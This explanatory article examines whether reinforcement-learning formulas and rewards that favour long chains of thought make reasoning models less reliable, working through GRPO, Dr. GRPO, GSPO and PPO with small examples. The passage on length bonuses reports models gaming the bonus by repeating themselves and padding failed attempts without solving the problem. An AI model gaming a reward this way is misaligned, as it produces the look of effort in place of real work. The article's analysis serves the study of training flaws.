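# Does Rewarding Longer Reasoning Teach AI Models Flawed Problem-Solving?

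## How models are trained and tested to reason at length

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text, then usually fine-tune it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages and a later one, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

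A model spends roughly the same amount of computation on every token, so it can spend more on a hard question than an easy one only by writing more before it settles on an answer. This is much of the case for the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. At first users had to ask for one, with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", and the chains tended to be shallow and to run straight from question to answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were early examples. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists features of these longer chains that the older ones mostly lacked: the model checks its steps, goes back when it finds an error, and tries another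 approach when one stalls. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the chain.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A developer can use it to sample many responses and keep the most frequent answer, search over partial solutions, or have the model revise a draft repeatedly. When a model writes a single long chain of thought, the amount of test-time compute depends mainly on the length of the reasoning.

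Users and testers influence that length through a reasoning budget, either a token limit or an effort setting. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a November 2026 model, refers users to its advice on effort levels if easy requests take too long. Testers' budgets have become very large. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* give the model up to a million tokens for reasoning and running Python code. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model generated 275 million tokens on the firm's Intelligence Index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and ranked first of 74 models. A budget is only a ceiling or a request, so a model may use far less than it allows.

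### One round of reinforcement learning

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check answers, so developers can train models with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The alternative, a process reward, also scores the intermediate steps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on outcome rewards, samples several responses to the same question and scores each by comparing its reward with the group's average.

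Suppose the problem is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms, and the model produces four responses. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.

| Response | Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 |
| B | Halves top and bottom four times, then checks the result | 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 |
| C | Strikes out the 6 in each number | 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 |
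| D | Halves top and bottom, but miscopies 4/16 as 4/12 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.75 |

A program compares each final answer with the stored answer, 1/4, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.75. A response's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward, which here is the group average. (GRPO also rescales the advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, which doesn't change their signs.) The update adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of A, B and C become somewhat more likely and those of D somewhat less likely.

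A, B and C all receive the same reward, even though B is longer than A and C's method is nonsense that happens to work for these digits. If all four responses had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the question would not have changed the model.

The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a learned value model instead of the group average. This second network predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. DeepSeek preferred GRPO partly because the second network takes up memory, and partly because the eventual reward is hard to predict from the opening of a long chain of reasoning, where later steps may reverse earlier ones. The plain outcome reward has no term for length, but with either algorithm developers can add a length penalty, a term that lowers the score of longer responses.

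### The growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses

The best-known case of length and skill rising together is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled responses each. The mathematics reward worked as in the example above, and a second reward of equal weight checked the format, in particular whether the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

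Over 10,400 training steps, the average response grew steadily longer. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the MATH benchmark, the model soon got 90 to 95% of the easier problems right and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end as at the start. This seems to be a raw count, so some of the rise may be due to longer responses. But "wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked only after step 8,000, which length alone seems less likely to explain. In a passage DeepSeek called the "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model stops in the middle of solving an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", and goes back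 over its steps.

DeepSeek also raised the cap on response length once, doubling it from 32,768 tokens at step 8,200. Both length and scores then jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* elsewhere attributes the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with that jump. The jump does suggest that allowing longer reasoning helped, but how much is less clear. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer presumably earns nothing for accuracy, so some of the gain could have come from letting responses finish.

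Many people took the growth in response length as a sign of better reasoning, because DeepSeek had not fine-tuned the model on worked solutions or put length in the reward, yet the model wrote more, checked its work more and solved harder problems. The "aha moment" has since appeared in teaching texts such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treats response length as strongly correlated with reasoning ability.

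However, a correlation across the steps of one training run is weak evidence of what the extra length did. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the pretrained model that DeepSeek started from on 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. The paper also traces part of the growth in length to a bias in GRPO caused by length normalisation, which divides a response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens.

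*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses also lengthened on questions that the model always answered correctly, for which GRPO's advantages are zero. This happened on both training and test questions. Its explanation is that the model learns to write words like "wait" on hard questions, and the habit spreads to easy ones because the same parameters produce both responses. The growth was larger on hard questions, which partly supports the favourable reading. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which repeated the R1-Zero approach with a trillion-parameter model, observed the same growth on simple questions and called it "length inertia". DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. Overthinking, which means continuing to reason after the model could already give the correct answer, wastes tokens and does harm when the final answer is then wrong.

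Responses do not always get longer during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained two models, of eight and nine billion parameters, and the median response got shorter. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report from several studies that responses first shrink, while the model picks up basic skills, and lengthen only later. Rewarding length directly may not improve accuracy. When *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded longer responses in a small model that works with images, the responses grew substantially but accuracy stayed about the same.

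### What long reasoning has delivered

None of this puts the gains from reasoning models in doubt. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of original problems that each typically take an expert mathematician hours or days. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives scores on this benchmark of 2.0% at the starting point for the year's forecasts, 24% once OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had appeared, and 40.7% as the 2025 result. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports 94% by September 2026.

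Long chains of thought account for only part of recent progress. Todd lists test-time compute as one of four drivers, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software that lets models act as agents. Xia and colleagues describe more direct evidence that length itself can help. Experiments cut a model's chain short, or suppressed the marker that ends it so that the model kept going, and accuracy rose with the number of tokens. OpenAI and DeepSeek both found a roughly log-linear relation, meaning that each doubling of tokens raises accuracy by about the same number of points. So a developer who rewards correct answers and sees responses lengthen has some reason to be pleased, and anyone arguing against long reasoning has to show when and why it fails.

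### Reliability, and three separate claims

A flawed strategy is an approach that fails when the surface details of a problem change. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but striking out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. A model can use a flawed strategy in either short or long reasoning.

Reliability includes both accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and consistency when the model is asked the same question again. Sample accuracy is the share of single responses that are correct, while mode accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's sample accuracy on the AIME was 77.9%, and taking the most frequent answer over repeated samples raised its score to 86.7%. The gap between the two measures depends on dispersion, which is how widely a model's answers to one question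 scatter. If four of ten responses are right and the other six give six different wrong answers, the most frequent answer is correct, but a user who asks once will probably get a wrong one.

The soundness of the steps also matters, since response C above earned full reward without any sound steps. The written steps are also imperfect evidence of what the model did. Hu and colleagues list unfaithful chains of thought, in which the text does not match the model's internal computation, among the known failures of reasoning models. Finally, a reliable model expresses doubt on the questions it is likely to get wrong.

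The worry that rewarding longer reasoning teaches models bad problem-solving runs together three claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that training or testing favours length. It concerns how formulas, rewards, training examples and graders treat long responses. The claim could be true and the preference harmless, apart from the cost of the extra tokens.

Longer reasoning can also be less reliable. As Xia and colleagues note, shorter responses are often more accurate, but models may write more on hard questions, where they are more likely to fail anyway. Comparing a model's long and short responses therefore doesn't show whether length causes the errors. A better test varies the length while keeping the model and question the same. On some tasks, such tests have found inverse scaling, in which performance falls as a resource, here reasoning length, increases.

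The worry is that training that favours length causes models to reason less reliably. But a training formula could favour long responses, and a model could make errors when pushed to keep reasoning, without the formula having caused those errors. For instance, a tester might have asked for more reasoning than the model ever needed in training. To show causation, researchers would have to train the same model several times, change only how the training treats length, and compare the results. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) points out that two earlier studies in which extra reasoning hurt performance had varied length only when testing already trained models, which left open whether training for different lengths has the same effect.

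## How the training formula can favour long wrong answers

An outcome reward takes no account of length, but training can still favour long responses or short ones. The training algorithm has to turn one reward per response into an adjustment to every token, and a response may have a few hundred tokens or tens of thousands. Whether training favours a particular length depends on how the algorithm spreads the reward over those tokens.

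### The GRPO objective

Suppose that GRPO samples G responses to a question, and that response i has Lᵢ tokens and earns the reward Rᵢ. Leaving aside an optional penalty for drifting away from the original model, training adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ )

where the advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

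The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current model's probability for token t divided by the probability at the time of sampling. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. At the start of an update, when the ratio is 1, the formula pushes the probability of each token in response i up or down with a strength proportional to Aᵢ/Lᵢ.

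The formula's divisions by Lᵢ (length normalisation) and by the standard deviation of the rewards both matter here. Suppose a model answers a question four times and is right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The response lengths in the table are invented.

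| Response | Advantage in GRPO | Push per token in GRPO | Push per token without the two divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.00173 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00115 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00029 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00012 | −0.25 |

(Only comparisons within a column mean anything, since a developer can multiply all the pushes by a constant.)

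GRPO pushes down each token of the 5,000-token wrong answer a tenth as hard as each token of the 500-token one. Over many updates, short wrong answers should become rare faster than long ones, so the remaining wrong answers should be longer. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours shorter ones. If the correct response had been only 500 tokens long, each token would have received a push of +0.00346, twice the value in the table.

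The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The policy gradient, the textbook way to raise the expected reward, weights the change in the logarithm of that product by the advantage, which amounts to an equal push on every token. Dividing by length departs from this, and Liu and colleagues call the departure a bias, even though it makes the total push the same for all three wrong answers (500 × 0.00115 and 5,000 × 0.000115 both come to about 0.58).

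Dividing by the standard deviation affects the balance between questions rather than between responses. It gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If half the responses in a group are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If one in 64 is correct, that response has an advantage of +7.94 and each of the others has −0.13.

GRPO's main term has no effect when the responses to a question are all wrong or all correct, so GRPO's pressure towards long wrong answers comes only from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets and got a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other.

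### Removing the divisions

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which drops both divisions. The code replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. To compare the algorithm with GRPO, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, with each method on questions from the MATH benchmark, using a plain outcome reward. They then tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks.

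Under both algorithms, responses got longer as the reward rose. GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On the benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and was about as accurate. Liu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in length with a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had first been given extra training on mathematical text.

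Length still rose with reward after the correction, so the bias can't fully explain why responses grew longer. Some of the early growth may well be useful, while the later growth looks more like a product of the formula. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, so the experiment doesn't strictly separate their effects, although only length normalisation treats a long wrong answer differently from a short one. Accuracy was similar with and without the correction, which suggests that in this experiment the bias wasted tokens on wrong answers without noticeably increasing their number.

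PPO should not have this problem, because its objective adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by their number. However, Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by the length of the response. The practice is older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where developers pack text into fixed-length sequences and the division does no harm. Two of the five projects had used PPO to reproduce the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, so those reproductions don't show that the growth occurs without the bias.

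Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, compared how the lengths of correct and wrong answers changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, the wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer, while the correct ones grew only slightly. The researchers also tried a simpler procedure, which samples responses from the model and repeatedly fine-tunes it on them. Length stayed roughly constant when this procedure only raised the probability of correct responses. When it also lowered the probability of wrong ones, wrong answers lengthened much as they had under GRPO.

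This is fairly good evidence that the growth comes from training on wrong answers. But the formula may not explain all of it, because failures late in training come increasingly from hard puzzles, which may lead to longer attempts anyway. Leaving out the wrong answers also lowered this model's accuracy. It solved 53.6% of the test puzzles after training on correct responses alone, 65.9% after training on both kinds, and 71.4% after GRPO. For a model a third of the size, though, training on correct responses alone worked best.

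### How much the averaging matters

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, adds up the contributions of all the tokens in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. In the worked example the total is 8,500, so each token in a wrong answer receives −0.58/8,500, or about −0.00007, whether the answer is long or short. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *λ-GRPO* that GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO are all cases of one formula with different weights on each response. In how they average, DAPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a factor that is the same for every response in the group.

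Wang, Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes using either GRPO's averaging or DAPO's. The differences in average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks were negligible. The smallest model scored 35.9% with GRPO and 36.5% with DAPO, the middle one 42.8% and 42.6%, and the largest 51.8% and 51.9%. However, the experiment capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which leaves less room for lengths to diverge than in typical reasoning-model training.

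The effect also depends on the model at the start of training. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, GRPO's averaging left wrong answers much longer than correct ones when researchers used it on the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and training was unstable. Training was stable with a model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's responses. The likely reason is that the pretrained model's responses to the same question varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 1.10 times the mean, compared with 0.45 times for the other model. When all the responses to a question have similar lengths, dividing by length makes little difference to their relative weights.

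Practical advice on this point is contradictory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train models, attributes length bias to token-level averaging like DAPO's. It recommends giving each response equal weight, as GRPO does, which is the practice Liu and colleagues criticise. The disagreement is partly about what counts as neutral, since token-level averaging gives a long response more total influence on the update, while response-level averaging gives each of its tokens less. The policy gradient supports Liu and colleagues' choice, although *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier.

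### PPO on problems the model cannot solve

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that training lengthens responses because doing so reduces the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, not because the task needs longer reasoning. Their main theorem concerns PPO.

In PPO the advantage varies from token to token. It depends on δₜ, the change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next. At the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the value model's last prediction. Fatemi and colleagues call this final quantity R. The advantage of a token combines all the changes from that point on, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

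Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0.95, R counts in full at the last token, at 95% for the token before it, and at less than 1% for a token 100 places earlier. Over a long response these weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is 20. So the final reward directly affects only a short stretch at the end, however long the response is. If the program then averages over all T tokens, the average loss is roughly

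−R / (T(1 − λ))

Suppose a wrong answer gets a reward of −0.5 and the value model's last prediction was 0, so R = −0.5. With λ = 0.95, the average loss is 0.5/(1,000 × 0.05) = 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of that, 0.001, for one of 10,000. For a correct answer, R is positive and the loss is negative, so the shorter response has the lower loss. At λ = 1, the leading term is −R at any length, but errors in the value model's predictions can build up over the response and make training slow or unstable.

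The factor of T comes entirely from averaging the token losses. If the program summed them instead, as PPO's original formula does, the leading term would be −R/(1 − λ) for responses of any length. The theorem therefore largely describes the length normalisation that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code, although Fatemi and colleagues present their account as an alternative.

The argument also depends on assumptions about the value model. If the value model learned to predict −0.5 on a hopeless problem, R would be zero and the pressure towards longer wrong answers would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that its predictions don't reach the true value, because they start near zero and a penalty keeps them close to earlier predictions. The formula also leaves out an error of up to about ε/(1 − λ), where ε is now the largest change in the prediction between neighbouring tokens. This bound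 does not shrink as T grows. At 10,000 tokens, changes of 0.00005 per token could in principle cancel the 0.001 in the example. That is the worst case, since rises and falls in the predictions would partly offset each other.

To test the theory, the researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses and trained it on four problems from OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions. They chose problems the model had failed to solve even after many attempts, so every response earned −0.5. With PPO, the loss fell as the responses got longer.

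Fatemi and colleagues call this correlation direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. It is weaker evidence than that, because by their own formula the loss falls whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause. But the responses grew even though none of them was ever correct, so correct answers can't have caused the growth.

GRPO had the opposite effect on the same model, which soon produced outputs of fewer than 80 tokens when trained on four unsolvable OlympiadBench problems. All the advantages were zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the original model remained, and that penalty is probably smaller for short responses. On AIME problems that the model sometimes solved, both algorithms shortened its responses as accuracy rose.

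### The dispute over the stop token

Fatemi and colleagues also object to Liu and colleagues' explanation of GRPO. A longer response increases both the sum over tokens and the number that divides it, so they argue that the division alone doesn't imply a preference for length. They are right about the size of the loss, because while the ratios are close to 1, the average of 5,000 equal terms is the same as the average of 500. But Liu and colleagues' argument concerns how strongly the update pushes on each token, which still differs by a factor of ten in the worked example. Fatemi and colleagues use the same division themselves in a theorem on why GRPO reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

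Their alternative explanation starts from the stop token, the token that ends a response. If a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its stop token reduces the loss, so training makes the model more likely to continue past that point. If the advantage is positive, training makes stopping there more likely. This mechanism doesn't depend on dividing by length, so Dr. GRPO would not remove it.

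But the update also lowers the probability of every other token in the wrong answer. A 5,000-token response contains one stop token and 4,999 tokens at which the model continued. Making any of those 4,999 less likely makes stopping at that point slightly more likely by comparison. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up both effects for GRPO with DAPO's token-level averaging and find that the net pressure on length in a group is proportional to the average length of its correct responses minus the average length of its wrong ones. In the worked example, the correct response has 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones average 2,500, so the update should shorten the model's responses. On this account, training lengthens responses only where the longer ones were more often right.

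That is a good reply to the claim that negative advantages are enough to lengthen responses, but it doesn't settle the matter. Han and colleagues' sum gives every position the same weight, even though a model halfway through an equation would almost never stop there. One push at a point where the model might have stopped could matter more than thousands elsewhere. Their result also applies to token-level averaging, not to the original GRPO formula that Liu and colleagues criticised.

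### An algorithm that makes responses collapse

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, agree that GRPO's formula has a length bias, which should in theory lengthen responses when the model mostly fails and shorten them when it mostly succeeds. They consider the effect minor in practice because the correct and wrong responses in each step roughly balance, but they do not test this directly. They are mainly concerned with a related algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), where the bias works in the other direction and does a lot of damage.

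GRPO compares old and new probabilities one token at a time. These ratios can fluctuate a great deal, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. GSPO avoids this by using one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = (current probability of the response / probability at the time of sampling)^(1/Lᵢ)

The exponent brings the division by length back into the update. GSPO also clips whole responses, so a response drops out of the update if its ratio has moved too far. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, the limits developers often set remove more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and the division by length favours the short ones among them.

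The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with both algorithms, changing only the loss. GRPO made the responses longer, while GSPO made them shorter and shorter. When the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training questions, responses grew even under GSPO.

Their corrected algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the division. When they compared it with GSPO on two text models, LUSPO produced longer and more accurate responses.

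| Model and measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base: AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base: AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base: average response length | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct: AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct: AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct: average response length | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |

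The 2.9-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to about one of the test's 30 problems, but the larger model's gains of 6.9 and 17.1 points are harder to dismiss. Liu, Yin and colleagues report no comparison with GRPO, the usual method, for the text models, so those results show that GSPO's bias was harmful but not that LUSPO is better than GRPO. They did test GRPO on the image model, where it averaged 44.0% over six benchmarks, against 43.6% for GSPO and 45.6% for LUSPO. GRPO beat LUSPO on two of the six.

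A flaw in the formula favoured short responses, and removing it made responses longer and more accurate. This is hard to square with a simple version of the worry about long reasoning. The results don't prove that the extra length caused the improvement, because LUSPO also changes how much the model learns from each long response, right or wrong. But they do show that correcting a length bias doesn't always shorten the reasoning.

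LUSPO keeps GSPO's ratio, and *ReSPO* (2026) describes another way this ratio depends on length. Suppose training has raised the probability of every token in two responses by 0.1%. A 500-token response is then about 1.6 times as likely as before, and a 5,000-token one about 148 times as likely, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.001. The ratio is supposed to correct for how much the model has changed since it produced the response, so the long response gets far too little correction.

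### From longer failures to worse strategies

The mathematics shows that a training formula can favour longer or shorter answers, depending on the algorithm and how often the model fails, but it doesn't prove that the model learns flawed strategies. Each formula includes the reward, the length and the token probabilities, but not the reason an answer was wrong. A failed response of 5,000 tokens might take a sound approach and make one arithmetic error, or it might repeat the same steps without making progress, and the update doesn't distinguish between the two.

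GRPO still penalises long wrong answers. Their advantage is negative, so each update tends to make them less likely, though more slowly than short wrong answers. If long wrong answers merely replaced short ones, the model would be more expensive to run but no less accurate. The bias would damage problem-solving only if the habits in those long answers spread to questions the model would otherwise have got right. That is possible, but it needs separate evidence.

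Some evidence points the other way. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages as usual, then removed either the correct or the wrong responses before each update. Removing the correct ones tests the extreme case, in which a model learns only by having its wrong answers made less likely. Such a model might be expected to be long-winded and unreliable.

Mu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% on AIME 2024 before this training. It scored 36.4% after training on both correct and wrong responses, 35.0% after training on wrong ones alone and 34.0% after training on correct ones alone. On four benchmarks outside the training domain, it averaged 46.1% with wrong responses alone and 44.9% with both. A seven-billion-parameter model's AIME score hardly changed after training on wrong responses alone, but fell six points after training on correct ones alone. The researchers report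 that their findings held despite GRPO's length bias.

Limiting responses to 8,192 tokens lowered the smaller model's AIME 2024 score by 5.3 points when it had trained only on wrong responses, and by 3.8 points when it had trained only on correct ones. Training only on wrong responses therefore seems to have made the model more dependent on long reasoning, though with enough tokens to finish, it was about as accurate as the model trained on both.

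## Rewards, training examples and graders that favour length

Length normalisation favours long wrong answers by accident. Some developers have deliberately rewarded longer responses. Others have favoured length by fine-tuning models on very long solutions or by using graders that score longer text higher.

### A bonus for longer responses

An outcome reward gives a model little to learn from while all its attempts at a question fail. To address this, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, proposed an "exploration reward" for longer attempts. Hard problems tend to need many intermediate steps, so longer attempts have a better chance of eventually reaching a correct answer, which then earns the full reward and becomes more likely. The researchers also point out that their PPO setup penalises drift from the original model at every token. This penalty adds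 up over a long response, and the exploration reward offsets it.

The simplest version of their reward is

R = 0.8 × correct + 0.2 × (−C/L)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, L is the number of tokens and C is a positive constant. If C were 100, a wrong answer would earn −0.1 at 200 tokens and −0.01 at 2,000, while a correct one would earn 0.7 and 0.79. Correctness still matters far more than length, and the bonus flattens out, so most of the gain comes from no longer being very brief.

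With the outcome reward alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses did not get longer, and the model showed no sign of backtracking or checking its work. With the bonus, it backtracked and checked its work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses in mathematics without any bonus, but in programming it did so only with the bonus.

The evidence that the bonus improved accuracy is weaker. After training on 918 older AIME problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, or about three more problems out of 30, and from 81.6% to 83.2% on MATH. Ye and colleagues compare these scores with those of the untrained model, not of one trained on the outcome reward alone, so the bonus may have contributed little to the gains. Their Llama model rose from 50.6% to 73.4% on MATH problems, but fine-tuning on long worked solutions had already brought it to 70.2%. In the training that added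 the last 3.2 points, the exploration reward came from GPT-4o's scores for creativity and effort, not from the length formula.

### How models gamed the bonus

Ye and colleagues report that in many cases models collected the length bonus by repeating themselves. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried a bonus that does not flatten out:

R = L/Lmax + (1 if correct, −1 if wrong)

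Here each extra token raises the reward by the same amount, up to the limit Lmax. On a question the model can't solve, a wrong answer that uses a quarter of the limit gets −0.75. A response that reaches the limit without answering gets 0 if the program counts it as wrong, which is more than any finished wrong answer gets.

Rewarding length made responses longer, but more of them hit the length limit before giving an answer, and accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell when the researchers left the reward unchanged and trained only on questions where the correct responses were longer than the wrong ones. The exception was a reward for using words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", capped at 20 uses, which lengthened responses without the same damage. The researchers concluded that developers should let length develop through the model's own exploration and not reward it directly.

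An outcome reward doesn't guarantee stable growth either. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used PPO to train two models that had already learned to write long chains. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no bonus, responses grew until many overran the 16,000-token window, and accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, declined. (They used OpenRLHF, one of the programs in which Liu and colleagues found length normalisation, so the formula may have contributed.)

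To control the growth, Yeo and colleagues designed a "cosine reward", which changes smoothly with length:

R = r_end + ½(r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL/Lmax))

Here r_start is the reward at length zero and r_end is the reward at the length limit. For correct answers, r_start is higher than r_end, so shorter answers get more reward. For wrong answers, r_start is lower, so longer answers are penalised less. If the reward for a wrong answer runs from −1 to 0, a wrong answer at a quarter of the limit gets −0.85 and one at three-quarters gets −0.15. Exceeding the limit brings a separate penalty. This design is meant to make the model answer quickly when it can solve a problem and keep trying when it can't.

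The cosine reward made both length and training accuracy more stable, and scores on other benchmarks improved. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches. The repetition is predictable, because a reward for long failures has most influence on questions that the model can't solve, where adding text is easier than making progress.

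Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated word sequences, applied at the tokens where the repetition occurred. The penalty produced shorter chains and better benchmark scores than the cosine reward alone. This is good evidence that rewarding length can teach a model to repeat itself and that the repetition hurts performance. The evidence applies to rewards that explicitly penalize long failures less than short ones, which a plain outcome reward does not do.

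When Yeo and colleagues made the cosine reward for correct answers rise with length, responses grew explosively. Responses also got longer when they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to that for wrong ones. They interpret the second result as learned risk aversion, because if a correct answer earns little more than a wrong one, the model has to be more confident before it is worth stopping to answer.

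### Fine-tuning on long solutions

Before any reinforcement learning, many developers teach a model to reason at length by fine-tuning it on chains of thought from a stronger model. They collect many responses to each problem, keep those with correct final answers, and train the weaker model to predict every token in them. So the weaker model learns from the detours and repeated checks as well as the steps that led to the answer.

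Training on long chains of reasoning often works well. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either long chains from one model or short solutions from another. On MATH-500, the model trained on long chains scored above 70%, and its accuracy was still rising when the experiment ended, while the model trained on short solutions stayed below 55%. Reinforcement learning then added more than three points to the long-chain model's score and almost nothing to the other's. Because the long chains and short solutions came from different models, length may not explain the whole gap.

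Synthetic long chains of reasoning have worked less well as training examples than long chains copied from a reasoning model. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* compared 50,000 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 with 5,000 that the researchers had synthesised to include reflection and verification. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.0% on a set of MATH problems before this training, 82.9% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 19.7% after training on the synthetic ones, although both kinds made its responses longer. The comparison is unequal because there were ten times as many DeepSeek-R1 solutions, but Yeo and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction with about 200,000 examples of each kind. Their model scored 54.1% on MATH-500 with chains copied from a reasoning model and 48.2% with chains assembled from prompted steps.

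### Small models and small training sets

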